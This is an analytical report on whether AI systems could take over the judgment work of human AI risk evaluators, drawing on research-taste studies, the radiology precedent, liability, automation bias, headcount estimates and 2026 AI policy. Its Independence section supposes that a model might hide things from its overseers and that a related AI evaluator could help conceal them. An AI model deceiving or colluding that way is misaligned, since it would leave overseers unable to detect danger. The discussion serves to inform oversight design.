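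METR had seen the same weakness earlier in the year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents that finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify. The agents were "significantly weaker" at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize in an open-ended research task.

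### Why the results differ

| Study | Decision | What counted as correct | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiment to run next | Score on hidden test data | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Anthropic | Next step in a research session | Another model's verdict, with hindsight | 64% where the person chose badly; about 20% for models where the person chose well |
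| Reilly and colleagues | Next laboratory experiment | What the laboratory decided | 41% of criteria |
| Baig and colleagues | Better of two safety proposals | A confident researcher's preference | 60%, against 77% for other researchers |
| Kinniment and colleagues | How to design an AI evaluation | METR researchers' opinion | None useful |

AI does best on questions settled by fact and worst on questions settled by expert opinion. Differences between the models cannot explain this, because the same gap appears within a single model. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks with a visible score but did no better than chance on TASTE, although both tests concern AI research.

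Training is part of the explanation. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

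Fast feedback also helps during the task itself. On TasteVal, a model can read the result of a bad experiment and try something else, possibly many times within its 40 hours. On TASTE, it gets one guess and no feedback on it.

The remaining explanation is that if "correct" means agreement with experts, people have an advantage because they share training, habits and fashions with the experts who wrote the answer key. Some of the 17-point gap on TASTE may therefore reflect AI judgment that is different rather than worse. Finding out would require carrying out the rival proposals and comparing the resulting research.

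In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. In blind comparisons, doctoral students and AI graders judged the proposals against condensed papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist. Nearly all the leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder on how convincingly the design would answer its question, while GPT-4 beat him on this 9% of the time. The models mostly lost on whether the question was worth asking. But the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good, and Hall and Myers wonder whether that kind of quality gives an AI system any target to work toward.

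Their study also shows that models can improve at a task even when a computer can't check the answers. Models became much better at designing political science studies, although no program can certify such a design. This is probably because the field has well-established standards for separating cause from coincidence, which the models have read about in textbooks. Writing down better standards for what makes a dangerous-capability test valid would help human evaluators, but it would probably also help AI systems replace them.

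Models can also learn from a large archive of past decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked eleven frontier models to sort management research pitches into four tiers of quality. The models averaged 31% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on journals' publication decisions beat both the frontier models and human experts. It had learned what journals accept, which may not be what is true or important, but the human experts were also trying to predict what journals accept.

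People disagree about whether AI systems will learn taste as they learned to code. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. It also allows that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The question is how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. The political science designs suggest that some of it does, but the results on TASTE suggest that the transfer is far from automatic.

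### Where dangerous-capability judgments fall

Most judgments about dangerous capabilities belong near the bottom of the table because feedback on them is slow and often never comes. Evaluators don't learn whether they were right if they conclude that a model cannot help someone build a weapon and nobody tries, or if they conclude that it can and the company blocks the relevant requests.

Expert agreement is a poor substitute here, because the experts are often unsure themselves. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders training an AI judge on past determinations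 would have only a few, from about a dozen companies since 2023, and many would lack the best evidence. A developer could train one on its own confidential records, but would still not know which of its past verdicts were correct.

Of the five decisions, inferring what nobody tested looks the most exposed to automation. Evaluators can retest an old model a year later with better tools and find out whether it could do something the original verdict had ruled out. Each retest adds a scored example that developers could use for training, although slow progress at predicting experiments on TasteVal suggests that models may take years to learn this skill. Weighing conflicting evidence is also partly exposed. The agents on LabBench interpreted earlier experiments well, but models' carelessness about chance findings holds them back.

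Choosing the threat model and judging whether a test measures the real danger look safer from automation for now. METR's researchers rejected every evaluation the models designed, and nobody can run real experiments on the worst harms to generate better training data. The decision about acceptable risk can't be ranked this way, because nobody can check an answer to it for accuracy.

On this evidence, judgment takes longer to automate than execution, but the gap may be only a year or so for the parts of the job that can be checked. The gap for the rest is unknown, and may be partly due to the lack of any way to recognise a good answer. That lack also makes it hard for people to learn the skill or show that they have it.

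No published study appears to have given AI systems and experienced evaluators the same evidence from a real capability determination and compared their judgments. Such a study would not be especially expensive. Researchers could take the test results for Mythos 5 available in June 2026, remove Anthropic's conclusions, collect judgments from both groups and score them against the results of later testing. They could also ask both groups to list routes to harm, then have specialists check which routes each group found that the other missed.

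How the people worked would also matter. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments so that the comparison would be clean, but a senior evaluator in 2027 will have the best available model to work with. For anyone deciding whether to train such people, the useful comparison is between the model alone and the model with an evaluator who can overrule it. An evaluator who spots the model's rare bad judgments could be very valuable even if the model's judgments are better on average, but one who overrules good judgments as often as bad ones would make the decision worse.

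## Why people might keep the role even if AI judges better

People can keep a job because they do it better than machines, or because someone requires a person to do it. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), a framework for predicting how jobs will change, lists these reasons separately, as a "capability gap" and as "regulation and cost of error". Career advice tends to treat them as one. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says accreditation and safety rules help protect jobs in medicine, aviation, law and engineering from automation, but that protection does not depend on anyone's skill.

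Anyone training as an evaluator should know whether they are relying on having better judgment than AI or on a requirement that a human hold the role. An advantage in ability shrinks with each better model. A requirement might last for decades, or someone with the power to change it might do so within a week. A requirement also protects the post without protecting the skill, because an employer who needs a human signature but trusts the AI system's judgment more has little reason to pay for a good signatory.

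The two reasons affect each other. Legislators often require a person because the machines are unreliable, and they come under pressure to drop the requirement once the machines improve. Radiology is the usual test case.

### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's technical prediction, which lay within his expertise, from his advice about training, which depended on much outside it.

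The ten years have passed, and the advice turned out to be bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Pay is a better guide to demand than headcount, because training programmes limit how many new radiologists can enter. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, uses a slightly lower pay figure for 2025 and puts the rise since 2015 at 48%. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, so real pay rose by about a tenth.

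Rising demand explains much of this. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged, more people had insurance and scans became quicker and cheaper. Demand also rose when hospitals switched from film to digital images, with doctors across the United States ordering far more scans. At one hospital in Vancouver, the switch made radiologists 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, but nobody lost a job.

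Demand does not explain why software failed to do the extra work. According to Mousa, most programs look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that did not supply the training data. Radiologists also spent only 36% of their time reading images in a 2012 study of three hospitals, though the share is probably higher for the many who now work remotely.

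Regulation and liability also held the software back, though for most of the decade the rules probably mattered less than the software's own limits. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Even under that rule, good enough software would have cut the time each scan takes, so each radiologist could have signed many more scans and hospitals would have needed fewer radiologists. Instead, only about 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which alarms are false.

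That is changing in breast screening, where the software is strongest. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites two trials in which AI took over part of the reading with no loss of accuracy, cutting human work by 44% and 46%. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist, replied that AI-only readings would immediately kill patients (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*).

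Within a few years of software becoming good enough at reading mammograms, European regulators relaxed a requirement that had looked solid, that a radiologist look at every one. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without any radiologist looking at them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that this is the first clearance of its kind in the world. Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal. At least one radiologist must still read every scan that the software does not classify as clearly normal, and Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the product.

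### Where the comparison breaks down

AI risk evaluators have much less legal protection than radiologists. They need no licence, and no public insurer requires their signature before it pays. Anthropic's policy does require named people to rule on a risk assessment, but Anthropic can change that policy.

Cheaper scans increase demand for radiologists' work, because doctors order more scans and each one needs reading. Cheaper tests lead evaluators to run more tests, but they don't lead developers to release more models that are stronger than any before, and those models require most of the judgment. Radiologists were also competing with hundreds of separate programs that each did one thing, whereas a general-purpose model can attempt every part of an evaluator's job.

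Evaluators may be harder to replace than the people who read cancer scans, because their judgments are harder to test. Cancers that a screening program misses eventually come to light, so a company like Vara can run a trial to collect the evidence that persuades a regulator to remove the human reader. Nobody can run such a trial on judgments about catastrophes. The lack of evidence would slow a cautious regulator down, but a developer that answers only to its own policy could replace its evaluators without a trial.

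### Liability

When a model causes harm after an evaluator approved it, the victims will want someone to answer for it, and an AI system has no money to pay and no career to lose. Seth, in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, makes this case for medicine. Once the doctor has gone, the hospital, the care provider and the software vendor can each point to the others, and vendors already disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. (Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists.)

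If no person makes the judgment, a company or its insurer could still pay for mistakes. Digital Diagnostics sells a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and it promises to reimburse clinics for the program's errors if they followed the instructions. A court needs a defendant who can pay, and that defendant can be a company. Malpractice insurers have so far been reluctant to take on this risk. Mousa found that their contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program can harm many patients at once. Insurers have also asked governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want a quick decision either way.

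Neither an insurer nor an employee could pay for the worst harms, such as a pandemic. Accepting liability might still signal a person's skill, an idea that Bauer (2026) develops in *The Institutional Window*. AI makes everyone's reports look good, so clients can no longer tell from a report whether the provider would notice an AI system's mistake. A provider who would notice expects to pay out less often, so accepting liability costs them less. The signal disappears if the state or an insurance pool bears the loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, offers this as a theoretical model and does not estimate the effect of any actual law.

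The signal works as well for a firm as for a person, so liability is a good reason to keep a company or its chief executive accountable. Liability gives them a reason to employ a human evaluator only if the evaluator reduces their expected losses, which again depends on the evaluator's ability.

### Public acceptance

Whoever decides how much danger other people should face has authority over them, and the public may grant that authority only to someone they can question, dismiss or vote out. But people may also come to trust whatever performs best. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about automating a sample of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automation in 30% of the occupations with AI as it was at the time, and in 58% when they imagined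 AI that did the job better and more cheaply. They objected on principle to automation in only a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

Fraud examiner was among the jobs where people resisted AI even if it was capable. This is mildly encouraging, because examining fraud is closer to risk evaluation than most jobs are. But answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and people may accept more automation than they say they would. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

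An AI system's accuracy does not determine how much risk to accept, so a minister who left that choice to the system could not defend doing so by citing its accuracy. This would remain true however much AI improved. But the minister could make the final decision and still get all the factual advice from AI. Public opinion therefore protects the jobs of the few people who decide, and perhaps of those the public wants to see challenge the advice, but not of everyone who now prepares it.

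### Independence

An AI evaluator trained on similar data and by similar methods to the model it is testing may have the same faults, and so might overlook a danger. If the model had learned to hide something from the people who oversee it, a closely related evaluator might help to hide it. This argument never applied to radiologists, because a program that reads mammograms is not judging another AI system.

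Using a model from a different developer would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The models would still share some blind spots, because developers train on much of the same public text. It might also create a new conflict, because the other developer could gain from judging a rival harshly. An auditor could run several companies' models on its own computers and compare their answers. Researchers could then measure the remaining shared blind spots by planting known dangers and counting how often every evaluator misses the same one. If that rarely happened, the case for keeping a human evaluator would be much weaker.

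People are not automatically independent either. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry, and to rely less on payment from the companies they audit.

Still, this seems the best of the four arguments, because it can grow stronger as models improve. A more capable model could do more damage by deceiving people, and an AI system's assurance that there is no deception would be harder to check. But the human has to look at evidence that AI systems have not already selected and summarised, because a person who reads only the AI evaluator's report will miss whatever the evaluator missed.

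### Security clearance

Some evaluations depend on secrets, such as the details of a weapon or the methods an intelligence agency uses to break into networks. Governments share such secrets only with people who have security clearance, and some US testing of models' hacking ability is now classified.

Clearance rules keep out uncleared people, but they do not obviously keep out software that an agency runs on its own closed network. Secrets might even be safer with software than with a person, because the agency can log everything the software does and erase its memory afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly with an outside auditor, which would give the AI access that the auditor lacks. The agency would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the model and that its summaries were honest, which is the independence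 problem again. Secrecy alone protects cleared evaluators' jobs from other applicants much more than from AI.

### When the required person only signs

Even if a law required a human to approve every capability determination, the human might add nothing. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to overlook what it fails to flag. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and a second group read the same films without them. The first group found barely half of the cancers, while the second found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap, but a 2011 review also found that clinicians who received wrong advice from a system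 were 26% more likely to decide wrongly than clinicians who worked unaided.

Skill can also fade. Bauer cites a study of colonoscopies by experienced doctors. After they began using AI, the share of their examinations without it that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other researchers dispute whether AI was the cause. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes the general point that a person can stay formally "in the loop" while their practical ability to supervise changes.

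Bauer's model has an awkward consequence here. Let π be the AI system's failure rate, φ the speed at which people learn from its failures, and γ the speed at which unused skill decays. The share of cases that a person has to work through, rather than just approve, in order to stay competent is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As the AI system improves, π falls and h rises towards 1, because the failures that people learn from become rare. Bauer's illustrative figures put h at 75% for software development, where the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, where it fails 10% of the time. The model is too strict in assuming that people learn only from failures, and an employer could have them practise on old cases. But the model seems right that h rises as the AI improves. Someone who checks a very reliable system has to redo most of its work to remain worth employing, and few employers will want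 to pay for that.

People who keep the role may prefer to fill it with low-paid staff who sign off on the AI's work. Beger and colleagues set out three scenarios for 2035, and in one of them Christoph Agten imagines radiology splitting into tiers. A few well-paid specialists govern the AI systems, others perform hands-on procedures, and a large remote workforce audits AI output at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay. The rule requiring a human would still be in force, but many of the jobs it preserved would not require ten years of training.

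The signatory also takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which advises smaller companies on AI agents, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers". An evaluator would be in this position if they had two days to sign a report after AI systems had done the testing, analysis and writing.

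Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do wider damage. Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed system look acceptable, so agencies adopt it without fixing it, and responsibility shifts from vendors and senior officials to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. In AI evaluation, having a human evaluator would similarly be worse than having none if their signature led to the release of a model that nobody would have released on a machine's verdict alone.

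### Telling a real reviewer from a nominal one

Most of Green's cases involve large numbers of routine decisions, and *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes his remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". Capability determinations are rare and important, so there is more hope that they will be reviewed properly. Several measures can help show whether this is happening.

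| Measure | Sign of a real reviewer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Enough to read the evidence and redo part of the analysis | The time may go on paperwork |
| Order of work | The reviewer records a view before seeing the AI system's verdict | The recorded view may be too vague to be wrong |
| Rate of overruling | Above zero over a run of hard cases | Some of the overruled verdicts may have been right |
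| Planted errors | The reviewer catches flaws that colleagues have inserted | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
| Access and power | The reviewer can see raw results and delay a release | The reviewer may never dare to use the power |

The rate of overruling is the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread, because two reviewers with the same rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose an AI system gives 200 verdicts, 10 of them wrong, and two reviewers each overrule 10 verdicts, or 5%. The first reverses eight wrong verdicts and two good ones, which leaves four errors. The second reverses ten good verdicts, which leaves 20.

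A count of reversed verdicts would also miss METR's review of Anthropic's February report. This was plainly a real review, since METR thoroughly criticized the report's reasoning even though it agreed with the verdict.

Planted errors are probably the best test for this job, because a developer makes too few determinations in a year for any rate calculated from them to be informative. The developer could alter the file from an old case so that the reassuring conclusion no longer follows, then give it to the reviewer with an AI system's confident approval. Someone offered the job could ask whether the employer runs such tests, how long the last review took, when the previous reviewer last said no, and what happened next.

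## How many senior evaluation jobs exist

About 45 people probably hold senior evaluation roles at the main American and European organisations that test frontier models. The true number could be as low as 10 or as high as 140, because the estimate multiplies a rough headcount by two guesses. Most advertised evaluation jobs are for engineers.

### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy in September 2025, up from 400 altogether in 2022. Few of these 1,100 people evaluate models. McAleese classes only three of the 70 technical organisations as evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they employ about a sixth of the technical workforce.

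McAleese checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". One reader noticed that the new count raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the 2025 total might also be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the rise. The new count assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, which inflates the figures for early years but not for 2025. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount in 2025 than they first appear.

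A better reason to expect an undercount is that McAleese estimated the size of AI companies' safety teams largely from their research agendas and publications. An employee who spends the year on confidential risk assessments barely appears in those. McAleese also accepts that many people at these companies may work on safety only part of the time. The count is now more than a year old, and McAleese found that technical staff numbers had been growing by 21% a year.

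### Staff at the main evaluating bodies

The table uses McAleese's figures except for METR, which has a more recent one.

| Organisation | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 35 | All staff, August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | All technical work, including evaluations |
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | 50 technical, 25 governance |
| European AI Office | 50 | Governance |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed | 10 | Governance |
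| Anthropic | 40 | Technical safety research |
| OpenAI | 25 | 15 technical, 10 governance |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 30 technical, 10 governance |
| Meta | 5 | Technical safety research |
| Total | 299 | |

METR's figure comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. It fits METR's team page, which lists 25 technical and seven operations staff and has separate sections for leadership and policy. METR has therefore grown by about 13% since McAleese's count, more slowly than the field had been growing. Not all of its recruits evaluate models. Between March and June 2026, METR hired operations and policy staff as well as researchers, and gave permanent jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors.

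The figure of 19 for Apollo probably overstates its evaluation staff. Apollo Research writes in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations are now its second priority, behind research into whether and how future models will scheme against their overseers. It had three people in a new San Francisco office and hoped to have at least ten there by the end of the year, but only some of the posts it advertised were in evaluations.

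The company figures are the least reliable, and they could be too high or too low. They probably miss some people who assess risk without publishing, but they include many researchers who don't assess risk at all. McAleese counts 40 staff at Anthropic and classes them all under interpretability, the study of how models work internally, although some of them surely do other work.

The table leaves out SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking ability. Adding 20 to 50 people for the two together seems reasonable, but this is a guess.

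Adding up evaluation contracts instead of staff would exaggerate the size of the field, because the same few organisations hold several of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and METR and Apollo are among them. The teams are small as well. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which is about a sixth of its staff. (Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, but that money concerns future jobs.)

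### From staff to senior roles

Only some of these roughly 300 people work on evaluations, and only some of those decide, sign or formally advise on a risk conclusion.

METR provides the best public evidence on both shares. Kinniment and colleagues' November update on model capabilities lists eleven contributors, equal to almost a third of METR's staff, and METR was running other assessments at about the same time. The guess in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that only a tiny fraction of METR's employees, perhaps only a handful, work directly on model evaluations therefore looks too low. Half seems a fair central guess for the whole group of organisations. The share is probably higher at a specialist evaluator, and lower at a company whose safety researchers mostly study how to train or understand models.

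Fewer people write the risk conclusions. Three people contributed to METR's October review of how Anthropic had assessed the danger of misaligned models, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Two of them, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, also contributed to the capability update. Of the twelve people who worked on the two publications, a quarter worked on the one that judges a company's case about risk.

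That is a tiny sample, and the quarter could be too high or too low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, so a fuller one might have needed more people. Some of the other nine contributors presumably also helped decide what the capability results meant. But in a larger organisation, one senior official can sign off on the work of a dozen testers. The central estimate uses 20%.

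| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 | 450 | 600 |
| Share who work on evaluations | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Share of those who decide, sign or advise | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Senior evaluation roles | about 10 | 45 | about 140 |

The low case uses the headcounts as they stand, with nobody added for SecureBio or Irregular. The central case adds 50% to cover those two organisations, a year of growth and people McAleese missed. The high case doubles the total, in line with the largest undercount McAleese's reader suggested. All three cases exclude chief executives, board members and ministers, who may make the final decision but don't get their jobs by training as evaluators.

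Both percentages and the adjustment to the headcount are guesses. The share of evaluators who decide, sign or advise affects the result most. If the other two inputs stay at their central values, raising this share from 10% to 35% raises the result from 23 roles to 79. Varying the headcount gives 30 to 60 roles, and varying the share who work on evaluations gives 32 to 59. The result reaches 10 or 140 only if all three inputs are wrong in the same direction, so a number between about 20 and 90 is more likely.

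Part of this uncertainty is about who counts as an adviser, which better data would not settle. For example, an evaluator might run the tests and also draft the paragraph on risk that the organisation's leaders later adopt. The central estimate would be 225 if everyone who worked on evaluations counted, but it might be closer to 20 if only people with a formal right to approve or reject a conclusion did.

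The central percentages give three or four senior roles at METR. METR probably has more, since it plans to publish risk assessments based on the work of its six people at Anthropic, and it reviews other companies too. Small independent evaluators may well have a larger share of senior people than the estimate assumes. But METR is so small that even ten senior roles there would raise the central total only to about 50.

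### What employers advertise for

Most current vacancies are for execution work. In mid-2026, METR (2026) was offering $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to manage the cloud systems it runs its tests on. Applicants needed at least eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure, but familiarity with AI safety was optional and counted as a bonus.

METR's main research vacancy, for a "Member of Technical Staff", paid $285,548 to $503,116. METR had merged several earlier vacancies into it, including one for leaders of research streams, but was hiring mainly for the team that runs evaluations. A fuller description of the job on that team, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, lists software engineering, speed and attention to detail as required skills. Research taste, meaning a sense of which questions and analyses are worth pursuing, is only "nice to have". The job still involves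 some interpretation, because METR wants the team to write up conclusions and have "great takes on what matters for risk".

The UK AI Security Institute had eight listings on its jobs page. Four were invitations to express interest, which may not lead to a post, and two were for engineering jobs. The clearest senior evaluation role was to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. One of the four invitations was for future research directors, a role that would probably also count as senior evaluation.

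In June 2026 the operator of an AI safety job tracker claimed that evaluation and related testing roles were growing faster than the rest of the field. This is weak evidence, because the operator gave no counts and has an interest in drawing attention to the job market. The operator was also describing a shift towards practical engineering, so even if the claim is true, it is little evidence of demand for senior judgment.

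Employers rarely publish pay for jobs that depend mainly on judgment. The closest example is a METR research job that paid $250,000 to $450,000. METR wanted someone who could assess other researchers' work on a range of problems, catch mistakes early and know when to insist on rigour. Both ends of that pay range are lower than for the evaluation execution job. The advertisement is undated, so the difference may only reflect a later pay rise, but the published figures don't show that METR pays extra for judgment.

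METR's budget is harder to establish. Impala's nonprofit database page *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists a 2025 budget of about $8.2 million. Paying 35 people the minimum advertised technical salary would cost about $10 million before rent or computing, so either METR's budget has grown since then or many of its staff earn less than that minimum.

### Whether a shortage of people means more senior jobs

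Barnes, who founded METR, says that METR wants to be many times larger and can raise the money, but cannot find enough suitable people. If that is right, the current headcount understates the number of jobs METR would create if better candidates applied. This is the best evidence against treating 45 as a limit.

METR's vacancies suggest that it mainly needs engineers, and training more people to judge risk would not fill those posts. But vacancies are a poor guide to senior hiring, because an organisation can promote someone it already trusts or create a post for an outsider it wants. METR is open to paying "very experienced and exceptional researchers" much more than its stated range, which suggests that it would create a post for the right person. The lack of a suitable advertisement therefore does not prove that there is no job for a well-known virologist or security researcher.

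Planning a large training programme on the same assumption would be riskier. Suppose there are 45 senior roles, the number stays the same and each holder stays for four years. About 11 posts would then open each year, close to the ten in the earlier illustration. A foundation that trained 200 people a year would produce about 18 trainees for every opening, and they would also compete with people already working at METR, the UK institute and the AI companies. Even with 140 roles, there would be nearly six trainees for each opening.

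## What would make the number of jobs grow or shrink

The estimate of 45 senior roles is for late 2026, but someone who starts training now may not apply for one until 2028 or later. By then the number will depend on how often companies and governments want people to reach conclusions about risk, and on how long each conclusion takes. Companies and governments promised a lot of outside assessment in 2026. Few of these promises are binding, and the most prominent mainly concerns a kind of checking that needs little judgment of what a model can do.

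### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page document:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
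- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" convene the board committee by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline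 for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if it gave the auditor no work until 2028.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Its direct effect on senior jobs is probably small. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with outside evaluators, so they may not need to hire anyone. If each of the other four companies took on one lead auditor and one head of an internal team, that would add eight jobs, almost a fifth of the present estimate.

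Even those eight might not be senior evaluation roles, because the auditor's job under the accord is to assess whether controls work. Such audits are useful. Anthropic's weapons filters failed to run on some contractors' traffic for about a year, and a competent auditor could have found this by comparing the company's logs with its policy. But the auditor would not have needed to judge whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The accord creates a senior evaluation role only where a company also asks the auditor to assess how dangerous the model is.

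### What the law requires

The strongest duty to use outside evaluators comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they pose to society at large. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign. The Commission can enforce these parts of the Act, including with fines, from August 2026.

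The code has two exceptions to the outside evaluation requirement that matter for jobs. A developer can skip the evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, which probably exempts many routine updates. A developer can also skip it if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

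Because of the exception for failed searches, a shortage of evaluators reduces the legal demand for them. Training more people could therefore create some of the jobs they fill, which is a reason to invest in training that the current headcount does not reflect. But training individuals is not enough on its own, because developers need organisations with secure computers, engineers and insurance.

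California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. As enacted, it does not require them to commission an audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after negotiations that brought it close to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and the office will presumably need at least a few people who can judge the quality of risk assessments.

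These laws give an auditor little to check. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations mostly require a company to have some kind of safety policy, with few rules about what the policy must achieve. An auditor can report whether the company followed its policy, but has no outside standard for judging whether the policy was too weak.

Congress could change the number of jobs. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

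- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticised an earlier version for lacking truly independent verification.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

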